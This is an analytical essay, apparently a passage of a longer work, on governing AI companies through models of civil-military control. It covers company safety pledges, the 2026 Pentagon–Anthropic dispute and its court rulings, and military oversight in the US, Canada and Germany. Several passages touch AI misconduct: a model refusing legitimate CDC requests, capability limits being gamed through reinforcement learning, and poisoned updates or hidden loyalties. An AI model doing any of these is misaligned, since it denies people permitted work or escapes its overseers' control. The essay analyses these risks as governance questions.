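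The clearest sign of a norm shared across companies came in 2026, when employees of Google and OpenAI signed letters supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. Their employers compete with Anthropic for the same customers, so neither company loyalty nor money explains the signatures well. However, signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the letters did not bind any employer.

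They also took a side against an elected government, much as officers do when they resign over a policy. The same solidarity that would lead engineers to refuse to help a chief executive seize power also leads them to organize against the government's defense policy. A government that wanted neutral AI companies might welcome the refusal but be much less pleased by the organizing.

### Pledges by the companies' leaders

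AI executives have made many promises of their own, and some have kept them. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would help someone build a biological weapon, so it applied stricter security and misuse protections to the model, as its safety policy required.

AI companies have also changed other promises when they became hard to keep. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons after the Maven protest, but removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy allowing it to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its own policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, reasoning that stopping alone would not help if its rivals carried on. Later that year, OpenAI's agreements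 with embedded evaluators gave them less access than Altman had promised.

No outside body had to approve any of these changes. Two of the companies gave much the same reason, that careful companies lose ground to careless ones. The leaders may have been sincere. A surgeon who refuses to operate without consent does not lose patients to one who skips it, because every surgeon has to follow the rule. A company that makes a promise alone has no such protection, and the pressure to break the promise grows as the gap between competitors narrows.

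On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

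They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N points in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no company could go below without permission.

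Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. A company can improve a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks, without making it much better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a perplexity limit to push companies toward that method, which could let them obey the limit while their models became steadily more dangerous.

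This exchange is closer to a profession setting its standards than anything the companies had done separately. Rivals discussed a common rule in public, and one handed over data that the other could use. However, the proposal has problems that a better measure would not solve. It leaves open who would take the measurements, who would judge the safeguards and what would happen to a company that cheated. Companies outside the agreement would gain on those inside it. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

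### Building the missing conditions

AI development has no licensing, no expulsion from the profession and no professional body independent of employers, but legislatures could create versions of each. Mittelstadt proposed starting with licenses for developers of high-risk systems. He thought it odd that doctors and other professionals need licenses but the people who build systems to replace their judgment do not. His proposal fits with licensing only a few critical roles at frontier companies.

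Executives would need a different test, since passing an examination in machine learning does not make someone fit to run an AI company. Dutch banking law offers a model. Before a bank's directors take office, regulators assess their suitability, including whether they act with integrity. A similar law for AI companies would let a government block leaders it disliked, which is a method of subjective control. The law would therefore have to list the grounds for refusal, exclude political views from them, and allow an appeal to a court.

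The OpenAI crisis suggests why expulsion from the profession matters. The board could dismiss Altman from one company, but it could not stop another from hiring him and most of his staff. If an independent tribunal had barred him from leading any frontier company, Microsoft's offer would have been worth much less. A tribunal would also have had to hear his side and publish its reasons, which might have made the decision easier for the staff to accept.

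But expulsion would be a slow and incomplete remedy. The Dutch cases closed in 2023 had taken an average of 541 days, so an AI tribunal would need the power to suspend people while it investigated. A ban in one country would not stop a researcher from working in another. A founder who holds most of a company's votes could obey a ban and still choose who runs it, unless the tribunal could also make him give up his voting rights.

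The main lesson of the Dutch record is that the body hearing cases should be independent of employers, because one that relies on them for its cases will learn mainly about misconduct that embarrasses them. An AI body would need its own investigators, access to internal records and a confidential way for staff to report their superiors. Staff would also need legal protection, because Mittelstadt notes that employees who put the public ahead of the company often suffer serious personal consequences.

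The disciplinary body's power could come from a charter. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a rule that only companies with a federal charter may develop AI. Under this rule, a regulator could impose governance requirements on the companies and revoke the charter of one that behaved unsafely. As a condition of the charter, a legislature could require a company to admit the disciplinary body's investigators and remove anyone the body barred. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also consider letting AI safety organizations appoint some directors, but they caution that novel forms of corporate governance may lull regulators into doing too little.

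A legislature that wanted to act soon would probably do best to start with the independent body and its reporting channel. Agreeing on a licensing curriculum could take years, and a tribunal needs clear rules before it can bar anyone fairly. A reporting channel needs neither, and it would help most in the case a government should fear most, when a chief executive asks a small team to do something in secret. An engineer on that team can now refuse, resign or sign a letter. An independent body would also let the engineer report the request to investigators whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

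## How the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests each model

AI companies have mostly abandoned their promises under pressure from competitors, but in early 2026 Anthropic came under pressure from the US government. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the company to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government's response was legal.

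### From a contract term to two courts

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounted this history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick and attack a target without a human decision. At first the Pentagon saw no danger in these limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

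That fall, while negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", a standard under which only the law limits what the military does with a model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put similar language into every contract for AI services.

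Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop the limits on Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

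The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the formal justification afterward in a four-page memorandum dated March 2.

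Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war.

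On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law about sabotage by "an adversary" | A 2018 law about sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
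| Was there a risk? | The government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon had ample support, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
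| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The statutes' wording explains part of this disagreement. Lin read the 2010 law as a defense against covert acts by hostile parties, not against a supplier that openly rejects a contract term. Congress worded the 2018 law more broadly, but Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to other threats. The courts also reviewed different acts, since Lin's case included the announcements of February 27. But they also disagree about the government's motive, which the statutes' wording cannot explain.

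On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

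### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's position starts from the principle that elected leaders and the people they appoint decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also denied that the department wanted to do what Anthropic feared. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

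The Pentagon objects to the two limits because, it argues, a contract limit gives the supplier a say in whether a particular operation breaks it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said that during a military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a comment to a software vendor. He wrote in his memorandum that these events, and Anthropic's statements to the press, had turned a manageable business negotiation into an unacceptable threat.

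He also argued, in Lawfare's summary, that the model itself might have undisclosed guardrails that carry out the company's "private view of morality" and could endanger soldiers and civilians. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon's side, takes a more moderate position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier on which missions depend creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

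The principle is stronger than the evidence Michael offered for the threat. His memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. By summer the government's lawyers had dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

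The account of the December meeting is harder to dismiss. Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions, but she did not find that Michael had invented the remark. A commander who needed a supplier's permission during an attack would lose some authority to that supplier. That was a reason to reject the arrangement, but the Pentagon could have done so without calling the company a security threat.

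### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed with part of the Pentagon's principle. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave different reasons for his two exceptions. He said Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes would have grave consequences. On surveillance, he worried that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

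In an email to Michael on January 15, Amodei presented both limits as expert advice. He said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise in its own operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, built on that offer in the appeal. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), he said that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. Thayer would also let a company walk away from government business, and Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. So there was little dispute that the two sides could stop doing business with each other. They disagreed over whether the government could do more than that to a company that had said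 no.

Anthropic weakened its case by appealing to its values as well as its expertise. It said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode its founding purpose. A company may have such values and act on them, but they give it no special claim to be right about surveillance policy. An official who heard both arguments could reasonably suspect that better test results would not have changed Anthropic's mind.

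### Expert judgment or private veto

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons has a technical reason and could lapse if Claude became reliable enough. Amodei referred to what "today's technology" can do. The reason for the limit on mass surveillance is political. A better model would make such surveillance easier, so only a change in the law, or in what the public accepts, would address that worry.

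Autonomous weapons are therefore closer to the professional's field, where Huntington's officer would warn and a civilian would decide. Anthropic can measure the error rate better than anyone, but how reliable a weapon must be depends on how many wrong targets a government will accept in return for a military advantage, which is not an engineering question. Huntington's exception for militarily absurd orders might cover an order to use a weapon that often attacked its own side, but not an order to use one that made somewhat more mistakes than soldiers do.

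Surveillance lies further outside that field. Whether a model collects more data than its user asked for is a technical question, but a legislature should decide whether the government may combine data it can already lawfully obtain. American agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without warrants, for example, and a capable model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Atkinson's duty to third parties gives Anthropic more support here, since it would cover Americans under surveillance. But he argued from orders as extreme as Hitler's, and the duty is much harder to apply to a lawful data program.

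A military officer would not have been entitled to refuse as Anthropic did. Officers may refuse unlawful orders, but they may not refuse a lawful order on the grounds that the law is out of date. They may ask to leave the service, however, and Anthropic's offer to help with the transition resembles a resignation more than a mutiny. The company had no power to make the Pentagon remain a customer. Its limits on the military's use of Claude were also only contractual, and because it could not see that use, it could at most have complained about a breach it happened to learn of. "Veto" therefore overstates the power the two clauses gave Anthropic, unless the Pentagon could find no good substitute for Claude.

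Officers also have less freedom than contractors to argue in public. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei called much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon "straight up lies". An officer who wrote that might face a court-martial, because American military law punishes officers for contemptuous words about the president or the secretary of defense. The law is milder toward civilian employees and contractors, whose right to speak on public matters courts balance against the government's need to get its work done. Lin held that this test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, but added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

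Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The case was about what the government may do to a supplier, so their support doesn't show that they would have let a serving officer refuse an order.

### Lawful control or punishment for disloyalty

The test of whether a measure targets conduct or allegiance has different results for different parts of the dispute. The "all lawful uses" clause concerned conduct, since it named no party and a later administration would inherit the same right to use the models. Anthropic's two limits were also nonpartisan, since every version of its Pentagon policy had contained them. In terms of objective control, both sides began with positions that could survive a change of government.

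In the announcements of February 27, by contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "ideology" and promised a switch to a "more patriotic service". The ban covered agencies with no role in national security, and the boycott covered business unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the boycott. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. If so, the announcements were aimed mainly at other AI companies and contractors.

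She also found that officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. Three days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports another inconsistency. Government lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

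The government replied that continued negotiation proved its quarrel was not about speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin saw a problem with the second claim, because the government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever terms the contract gave the Pentagon. By that reasoning, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the terms.

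The D.C. Circuit nonetheless found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the term, not because it supported regulation. The court's explanation fits a decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, because a military can insist on terms and drop a supplier that rejects them. The demand was ordinary civilian control, and the exclusion may have been too. The court's explanation is much less convincing for the ban and the boycott, which look like punishment for disloyalty and are the actions most likely to teach other companies to agree with whoever is in power.

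Feaver's theory fits the case imperfectly. He would count officers who campaigned publicly against a policy as shirking, and Amodei had published an essay and given an interview while negotiating. But Anthropic, unlike an army, could lawfully decline to work for the state. It also hid nothing, and most monitoring is meant to discover hidden behavior.

Punishment did not make Anthropic comply, even though the company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Its leaders may have cared more about the limits than about the money, or expected to gain customers and recruits by refusing. Lin's injunction then removed most of the penalty within a month. The government's dependence on Anthropic also weakened the threat, since it needed Claude for six more months and soon wanted Mythos.

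Punishing a supplier can also discourage candor. Michael's memorandum listed an executive's question about an operation among its reasons for distrust, though nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. AI workers told Lin that the measures would chill professional debate. A supplier that reads the memorandum may withhold its doubts, including doubts about whether a model works.

### When influence over a model counts as a risk

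The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Katsas noted that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had repeatedly stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. He described Claude's training on a written constitution as one of three kinds of restriction Anthropic uses. He wrote that these restrictions, together with the dispute over the military operation, left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as intended. On this view, a supplier's power to shape its model can be a security risk even if the supplier has never misused that power.

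Lin gave a milder account of the best-known refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggested malice. Katsas was still right that the restrictions affect what government users can do, and a public health agency that could not get answers about disease had a problem, whatever the company intended.

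Every developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. If so, excluding one company does little about the risk, and a secretary could use the same reasoning against any supplier he distrusted while leaving a favored one alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic's petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

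Both have an interest in reading the ruling narrowly, and it does have limits. The judges deferred to the Pentagon on a record that included a refused contract term and a recent dispute, so they did not hold that trained refusals are always a risk. The 2018 law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but this may not restrain him much because courts review that determination with such deference.

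This is awkward for objective control, which leaves training methods to developers much as a state leaves tactics to its officers. States can do that partly because they run the academies and know what officers learn there, whereas Anthropic wrote Claude's values itself. A government has good reason to ask what a supplier has trained into a model that will advise its commanders. The poisoned update that the Pentagon feared is similar to the hidden loyalty that Forethought fears, but the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic intended such an update.

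Inspection would address that concern better than exclusion because it would apply to every supplier. The Pentagon and cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before deployment, and Anthropic took no part in judging the results. A state worried about subtler tampering could require the audits that Forethought proposes as a condition of sale. Developers would lose some privacy but could still decide how to train their models.

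If governments instead exclude suppliers because their models are trained to refuse some requests, suppliers will have a reason to remove those refusals. One example is Anthropic's rule against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, which need not apply to a military model. A model without this rule would be more predictable for commanders, but it would also be more likely to help a president carry out an unlawful order.

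### Who drew the line

Both sides relied on the law to determine which military uses of AI were acceptable, though it had not clearly done so. Michael complained of terms that would bind the military beyond the law, while Amodei said that the law had not caught up with surveillance by AI. If Amodei was right, it was Congress's job to fill the gap, and neither a supplier's contract nor a secretary's memorandum was a good substitute. This is the criticism of both sides that fits best with civilian control, and Forethought also calls for Congress to set the rules. A statute would bind every supplier equally, so a government could not reward the company with the fewest scruples, and it would remain in force after a change of secretary.

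Congress did little in the dispute. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more detail. Legal thresholds for AI quickly become outdated, so Congress would do better to specify who must test a weapon and who must approve the result than to write a reliability standard. It could also directly limit surveillance of Americans.

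So far, the line has moved with bargaining power. Anthropic drew it in its usage policy, and the Pentagon accepted it until it saw a reason to object. Hegseth redrew it in January 2026 by making "any lawful use" a condition of sale. Lin said the government could not punish Anthropic for arguing about the line, but did not say where it should lie. The D.C. Circuit left it to the secretary to balance the risks from a new technology. Under Hegseth's clause, the government's own lawyers initially decide what counts as lawful, often for operations that outsiders cannot see.

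## Which model democracies use

The Pentagon treated Anthropic partly as a contractor that had declined a job and partly as a disloyal subordinate. Democracies have had to choose between neutral service and loyalty in their own military officers for much longer than they have dealt with AI companies, and few have settled on one. They have a shorter history of dealing with private military experts, and most of their binding rules for frontier AI companies are less than two years old.

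### The American ideal and its two masters

American officers learn objective control as an ideal. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff in the Second World War, used to deflect questions about his politics by saying that his father was a Democrat, his mother was a Republican, and he was an Episcopalian. Urben (2025) adds in *Politicization of the Military* that politicians also have to uphold the ideal, by not using troops for political advantage.

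Huntington doubted that the Constitution allows this ideal, because it makes officers answer to both the president and Congress. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described the hardest case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil-Military Relations Under Trump, With Kori Schake* (2025). After the Civil War, President Andrew Johnson and Congress fought over how to rebuild the South. Johnson dismissed his secretary of war, whom Congress had tried to protect by law, and gave the post to Ulysses S. Grant, who was already the army's commanding general. Congress threatened Grant with five years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he took it. Grant judged that Congress had the higher authority over the army in peacetime, and Schake thinks he chose well. But to remain obedient, he first had to settle a constitutional question himself, and Huntington thought officers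 should leave such questions to politicians.

### Whether American control has turned subjective

Donald Trump fired fifteen senior generals and admirals in his first eight months back in office, by Urben's count. By November 2025, at least two dozen had lost their posts or influence, many against the advice of top commanders, according to The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025). Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, reports that General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, left in April 2026, weeks into the war with Iran. In October, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the chief planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sylvia's predecessor had reportedly clashed with Hegseth for months before losing the job a year earlier.

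Hegseth has also shrunk the top ranks. He said on September 30, 2026 that the department had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals through firings and cuts to positions, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"* (2026). Cook says Hegseth will complete the same cut by the start of 2027. Having fewer generals does not mean that those who remain are more partisan, so the argument is about who leaves and why.

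Urben accepts that presidents may install the officers they think will best carry out their policies. She objects that the administration removed people who seem to have done nothing except implement the lawful orders of the previous president. She calls the effect on those who remain "de facto loyalty tests". Hegseth's remark about generals who "clung to the woke department" supports her, since he was describing an outlook and not a failure of duty. So does the removal of the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, since military lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal and Hegseth had called them "roadblocks".

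The administration answers that the president is simply choosing the leaders he wants (Al-Monitor, 2026). Washington Examiner's *No, Trump is not creating a civil-military crisis* adds that presidents have shaped the officer corps since Thomas Jefferson tried to purge it of Federalists, and that senior officers resisted by the usual bureaucratic methods during Trump's first term. Hoffman and Schake (2026) recall in *A Wake for Objective Control* that only five years earlier, experienced scholars thought the crisis was that the military dominated the Pentagon's civilians. On this view, the dismissals restore control that earlier administrations had lost.

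That defence works for a general who obstructed policy. When Truman fired MacArthur, he released documents to show what MacArthur had done. Most recent dismissals came with little explanation. Officers who do not know why a colleague was dismissed have to guess, and the safest guess is that they should agree with the secretary. An unexplained dismissal can therefore work as a loyalty test even if nobody intended it to.

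Schake proposed two tests of healthy civil-military relations, whether the president can fire anyone he wants to and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. She thought the American military passed both and that the civilians were the ones behaving badly. But an army under purely subjective control would also pass, since it would accept dismissals and obey its own side. The tests can rule out a disobedient army, but only a change of president to one from the other party would show whether officers obey both parties.

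In September 2025 Trump gave a partisan speech at Quantico, Virginia, to hundreds of generals and admirals, who did not applaud. Younger soldiers and sailors had cheered similar speeches at Fort Bragg and Norfolk. Schake thinks commanders probably told those troops not to cheer, but adds that a commander who disciplined troops for clapping would risk his own job. This suggests that senior officers still behave as Huntington wanted, although the incentives above and below them favor partisanship.

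The drift also began before this administration and involves both parties. The share of officers surveyed at the war colleges who called themselves independents fell from 46 percent in 1976 to 22 percent in 1996. Senator Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, blocked all promotions of generals and admirals for eleven months over the Biden administration's policy of reimbursing travel for abortions. Schake says that Barack Obama asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs whether the officers on a promotion list were "our generals".

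The methods used to control the most senior American officers have become more subjective, though the officers' allegiance does not seem to have changed much so far. Lee (2025), in *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End*, thinks that obedience alone will not protect the profession. Doctors may refuse a patient's unethical request, but American officers must, on the usual understanding, obey any lawful order, so their profession is only as legitimate as the government that commands it. She wants senior officers to reconsider the norm against resigning in protest. Risa Brooks treats such resignations as political pressure on elected leaders, while Lee thinks they may now work more like whistleblowing. A resignation can be both, and which matters more depends on whether the order was merely unwise or helped to dismantle democracy.

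### Canada and Germany

Canadian officers have long wanted objective control, but their governments have never granted it. Kasurak searched military journals and similar sources from 1971 to 2009 and found 23 articles in which serving or retired officers discussed relations with civilians. For most of that time, Huntington's book was probably the only work on military professionalism that the great majority of Canadian officers knew, and many knew it only from excerpts. The officers argued for a military sphere with its own culture, but politicians mostly ignored them.

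Kasurak follows the dispute through defence policy, officers' complaints that civilians were taking over, the inquiry into Canadian soldiers' abuses in Somalia, and legislation on diversity. Civilians won each time, and he calls the result the triumph of subjective control. He also finds that it led officers to shirk and to feel alienated from their own society.

Officers who write journal articles about civilian interference are probably more aggrieved than other officers, so this evidence may overstate the alienation. Both Liberal and Conservative governments held office during these decades, and no party captured the army. Canada demanded that its forces resemble the society they served. This is closer to what Morris Janowitz recommended than to what party commissars did, though Huntington's definition of subjective control covers both.

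Germany went further and made shared values the foundation of its army. West Germany created the Bundeswehr in 1955, ten years after the defeat of the Wehrmacht, whose soldiers had sworn obedience to Hitler. The Bundeswehr's guiding idea, Innere Führung, combines modern leadership with civic education. Its ideal soldier is a "citizen in uniform" with the rights and political awareness of any other citizen. The Bundestag's *The principles of Innere Führung* calls the idea a conscious departure from earlier traditions, but says the law never defined it precisely. *Citizen in Uniform* credits it with embedding the values of Germany's constitution in the armed forces. The principle lasted as the Bundeswehr took in Wehrmacht veterans, then East German soldiers after reunification, and later went on missions around the world.

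Germany's attempt to tie its army to its constitution is subjective control by Huntington's classification, which includes attempts to tie an army to one type of constitution. But the German constitution lets parties replace one another in power, so an army loyal to it has a reason to obey whichever party governs. The German case therefore shows a difference between loyalty to a party and loyalty to a constitution with free elections, which Huntington put in one category.

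Germany also inspects its army through parliament. According to the Bundestag, the Basic Law provides for a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, who helps parliament oversee the military and protects soldiers' basic rights. Under the Bundestag's *Law on the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces*, the commissioner investigates when parliament or its defence committee gives an instruction, and can also act without one. Soldiers may write to the commissioner without going through their superiors. The commissioner reports to parliament every year, and parliament received the 67th report, the commissioner's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), in March 2026. Unlike a party's commissar, the German commissioner cannot give orders and reports to a parliament that includes the opposition.

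German courts have protected some refusals. In 2003 a major refused to work on a military software project because he suspected it could support the American-led war in Iraq. The Federal Administrative Court cleared him in 2005 on grounds of freedom of conscience. An American officer in his position would have had a much weaker case.

| Country | Features closest to objective control | Features closest to subjective control | Enforceable rules |
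|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A career officer corps with a nonpartisan norm | Unexplained dismissals, partisan speeches to troops | Congress's budgets and statutes, military and federal courts |
| Canada | Officers who claim their own sphere | Pressure to mirror society's values | Public inquiries, diversity legislation |
| Germany | Career soldiers who serve any elected government | Civic education in the values of the Basic Law | The parliamentary commissioner, soldiers' legal rights |

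All three countries combine the types but differ most in what they ask soldiers to be loyal to. The column on rules also matters for companies, because a state can inspect and sue a company even if its leaders never swore an oath.

### The trade-off between competence and control

States have dealt with private military experts less consistently than with officers. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why American policy toward these experts keeps changing. A state depends on companies for expertise it lacks, but it also wants to prevent shirking (poor effort) and "slippage", in which companies develop or use a technology in ways the state does not want, including letting rivals obtain it. Control makes companies less useful because rules slow them down or discourage the independent thinking the state was paying for, so a state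 can get more of either competence or control but cannot maximize both.

They classify methods of control by whether the state gives orders backed by sanctions or relies on cooperation and incentives, and by whether it builds its own capacity or writes rules for others. This gives four modes, and which one a state chooses depends on two pressures.

| | Moderate rivalry with other powers | Strong rivalry with other powers |
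|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building: the state and companies pool money and expertise | Centralised capacity-building: the state develops its own expertise to make companies dispensable |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation: voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | Hard regulation: precise, binding rules with monitoring and penalties |

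Fast technological change favors companies, because officials cannot keep up with them and can at most write rules. Strong rivalry with another state makes a government less willing to trust companies, whose interests may include selling to the rival. When both pressures are strong, the government needs the companies but cannot leave them alone, so it regulates them strictly.

None of the four modes depends on political loyalty. Johansen and Kruck come closest to it when they remark that states may cultivate good relations so that experts identify with the state's interests. Soft regulation offers companies autonomy similar to a profession's, but without requiring neutrality in return. Hard regulation resembles Feaver's monitoring and punishment, and centralised capacity-building taken to its limit would be a government laboratory.

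### Four American phases

Johansen and Kruck test the theory on one field, autonomous weapons, from the 1990s to the early 2020s.

In the 1990s both pressures were moderate. The United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI research was just coming out of a slump. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked alongside universities and companies. The results were mixed, and the Pentagon abandoned an early project to build a small weapon that would search for its own targets.

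From the 2000s to the mid-2010s, technology advanced faster while rivalry stayed moderate. Yearly AI patents almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, and the American drone fleet grew forty-fold between 2002 and 2010. The government funded private research, set few rules and encouraged companies to regulate themselves. It also no longer clearly understood what it was buying. For example, the Army relied on Boeing as a kind of partner in Future Combat Systems, a program for networked vehicles, and canceled the program after years of unrealistic requirements and weak oversight.

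Rivalry with China grew in the mid to late 2010s. The United States outspent China about seven to one in 2010 and 3.7 to one in 2015. The Pentagon put more money into its own laboratories and created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. It struggled to recruit people whom technology firms also wanted. A Navy plan for a combat drone changed so often that it ended as a refueling aircraft.

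By the early 2020s both pressures were strong. AI patents rose by 62.7 percent from 2021 to 2022, and in 2023 industry produced more than 70 percent of the large general-purpose models. The US government spent more on AI contractors and placed tighter restrictions on them. It banned exports of advanced AI chips to China, barred agencies from buying Chinese drones and tightened testing of the drones the military used.

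The pressures and modes match well, and Johansen and Kruck show that this account fits better than party politics does. The move toward state capacity began under Obama, a Democrat, and peaked under Trump, a Republican, which is the reverse of what their parties' views on business would suggest. But they illustrate the theory with the country and the field that inspired it, and they choose where each phase begins and ends. They also list the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons under capacity-building, although it is a set of rules. And much of the hard regulation concerned trade with China, so it is weaker evidence of how closely the state watched American developers.

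### After the early 2020s

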